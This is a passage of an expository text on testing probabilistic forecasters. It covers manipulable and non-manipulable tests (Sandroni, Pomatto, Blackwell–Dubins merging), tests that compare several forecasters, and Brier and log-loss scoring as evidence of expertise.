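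A countable list of rules is enough if the observer also has a countable list of candidate processes that includes the true one. For each candidate, we add rules that mark the days when the candidate's probability lies in one narrow interval and the forecast lies in another. If the forecasts kept differing from the true probabilities by more than some fixed amount, one of these rules would detect this. A forecaster who passes them all must therefore eventually forecast the next observation accurately, so passing is a sign of learning rather than manipulation. The forecaster need not know in advance which candidate is true, because a mixture of all the candidates merges with each of them.

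### Tests of a complete theory

An observer could ask an expert to announce a whole probability measure before any data arrive, instead of making daily forecasts. Sandroni proved in 2003 that if a test of this measure always reaches a verdict in finite time and rarely rejects the truth, an impostor can pass it with high probability on every sequence by choosing the measure at random. Foster and Vohra trace this to the fact that a random choice among processes is itself a process. An impostor who knew which mixture of processes generated the data could pass with high probability by announcing that mixture. A minimax theorem then implies that a single random strategy works on every sequence.

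The impostor can fail if the test may take unlimited time before accepting anyone. Pomatto describes such a test. For each announced measure P, we choose n so large that P gives a probability below 1% to the event "the first n observations are ones, but a zero appears later". For a fair coin, n = 7 is enough. We reject the expert if this event happens, so a truthful expert fails with probability below 1%. An impostor who picks at random from finitely many measures is certain to fail if the data begin with enough ones, followed by a zero.

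The test works because these events shrink to the empty set as n grows, so by countable additivity their probabilities tend to zero. This can fail if an opinion is only finitely additive, meaning that probabilities need not add up over infinitely many events. Suppose an expert is certain that a zero will appear but assigns probability zero to each possible date for the first one. For every n, the expert then assigns probability one to the first zero appearing after date n, so we can't choose a suitable n.

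Pomatto and colleagues prove that this problem is general. They consider tests that reject only from finite data, and opinions that satisfy Savage's axioms, which allow probabilities that are only finitely additive. If experts may hold any such opinion and the test rejects a truthful expert with probability at most 5%, an impostor can pass with probability as close to 95% as they like, whatever sequence occurs.

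The result changes if every opinion must have the Blackwell–Dubins property, meaning that it merges with every opinion that is absolutely continuous with respect to it. There is then a test that rarely rejects a truthful expert, and for every strategy an impostor might use, there is a finite history after which the impostor is certain to fail. Pomatto and colleagues build this test by fixing one infinite sequence. For each opinion, they choose an initial part of that sequence to which the opinion assigns a probability below 5%. The test rejects an expert who states that opinion if the data begin with that part.

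Countably additive opinions have the Blackwell–Dubins property by the original theorem. An opinion lacks it exactly when it is a mixture of two different opinions that agree about every finite history. No data can then favour one over the other, so the mixture never merges with either. In the earlier example, one opinion was that a coin would stay fair, and the other was that it would switch to endless zeros at an infinitely remote date. Two different countably additive opinions can't agree about every finite history, because the probabilities of finite histories determine all their other probabilities.

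Even a test that impostors cannot manipulate may have little practical use. Foster and Vohra note that the time before an impostor fails can be extremely long and depends on the impostor. They also describe a more practical obstacle to manipulation, a fast test designed by Lance Fortnow and Vohra that an impostor can pass only by factoring large numbers.

### What a good record supports

A good record shows that the forecasts agree with the data on the days we checked. To conclude that future forecasts will be accurate, we also need an assumption about the process, such as that it belongs to a countable list of candidates.

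Comparing forecasters gives more information than testing one alone. In *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, Feinberg and Stewart (2008) check whether each forecaster is calibrated on the days picked out by the others' forecasts. A forecaster who knows the true process passes this test whatever the others do, while a false expert fails it for all but a topologically small set of true processes.

Scores also reflect differences that calibration misses. The Brier score is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome. It is the sum of the calibration error and the refinement, which measures how much outcomes vary among days with the same forecast. On the alternating sequence, the constant forecast of 0.5 has a calibration error of 0 and a refinement of 0.25, for a score of 0.25. The forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 have a calibration error of 0.01 and a refinement of 0, for a score of 0.01,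 which is much better because lower scores mean smaller errors. Since anyone can make the calibration error small, *Calibeating* recommends judging expertise by the whole score.

Log loss gives a direct test of whether a prior has a grain of truth. Suppose the prior gives the true process weight w, and we choose a rival forecaster in advance. The probability that the rival's total log loss ever falls below the prior's by more than ln(1/w) + ln 100 is at most 1%, because the rival's likelihood ratio against the true process is a martingale that starts at 1. Even for a weight of one in ten billion, this limit is only 27.6. If a forecaster is certain that a coin is fair, but it actually lands heads with probability 0.65, a rival with a uniform prior over the coin's bias has an expected lead of about 43 after 1,000 tosses, which is above that limit.

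As we saw, a lead that grows like ln n is compatible with accurate short-range forecasts, but one that grows in proportion to n is not, at least if the forecasts stay away from 0 and 1. We can see the lead only if we have a suitable rival. The constant forecast of 0.5 has a log loss of 0.693 on every toss, however the coin lands, so its loss alone can't show whether it is accurate.

Repeated large swings in the weights, as in the example of a fair coin and two wrong hypotheses, are also strong evidence that the prior is wrong. A Bayesian who gives a hypothesis a weight of 98% must give a probability of at most about 2% to that weight falling to 2%, and at most about 0.04% to it falling to 2% and then returning to 98%.

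Other failures show up in the record too late or not at all. If a coin will switch to endless zeros at step N, a forecaster who rules this out has a perfect record until then. On M's diagonal sequence, M keeps making errors, but no computable rival's lead over M keeps growing. A record also can't test forecasts about situations that never arise, such as what players who always cooperate expect to happen after a defection.
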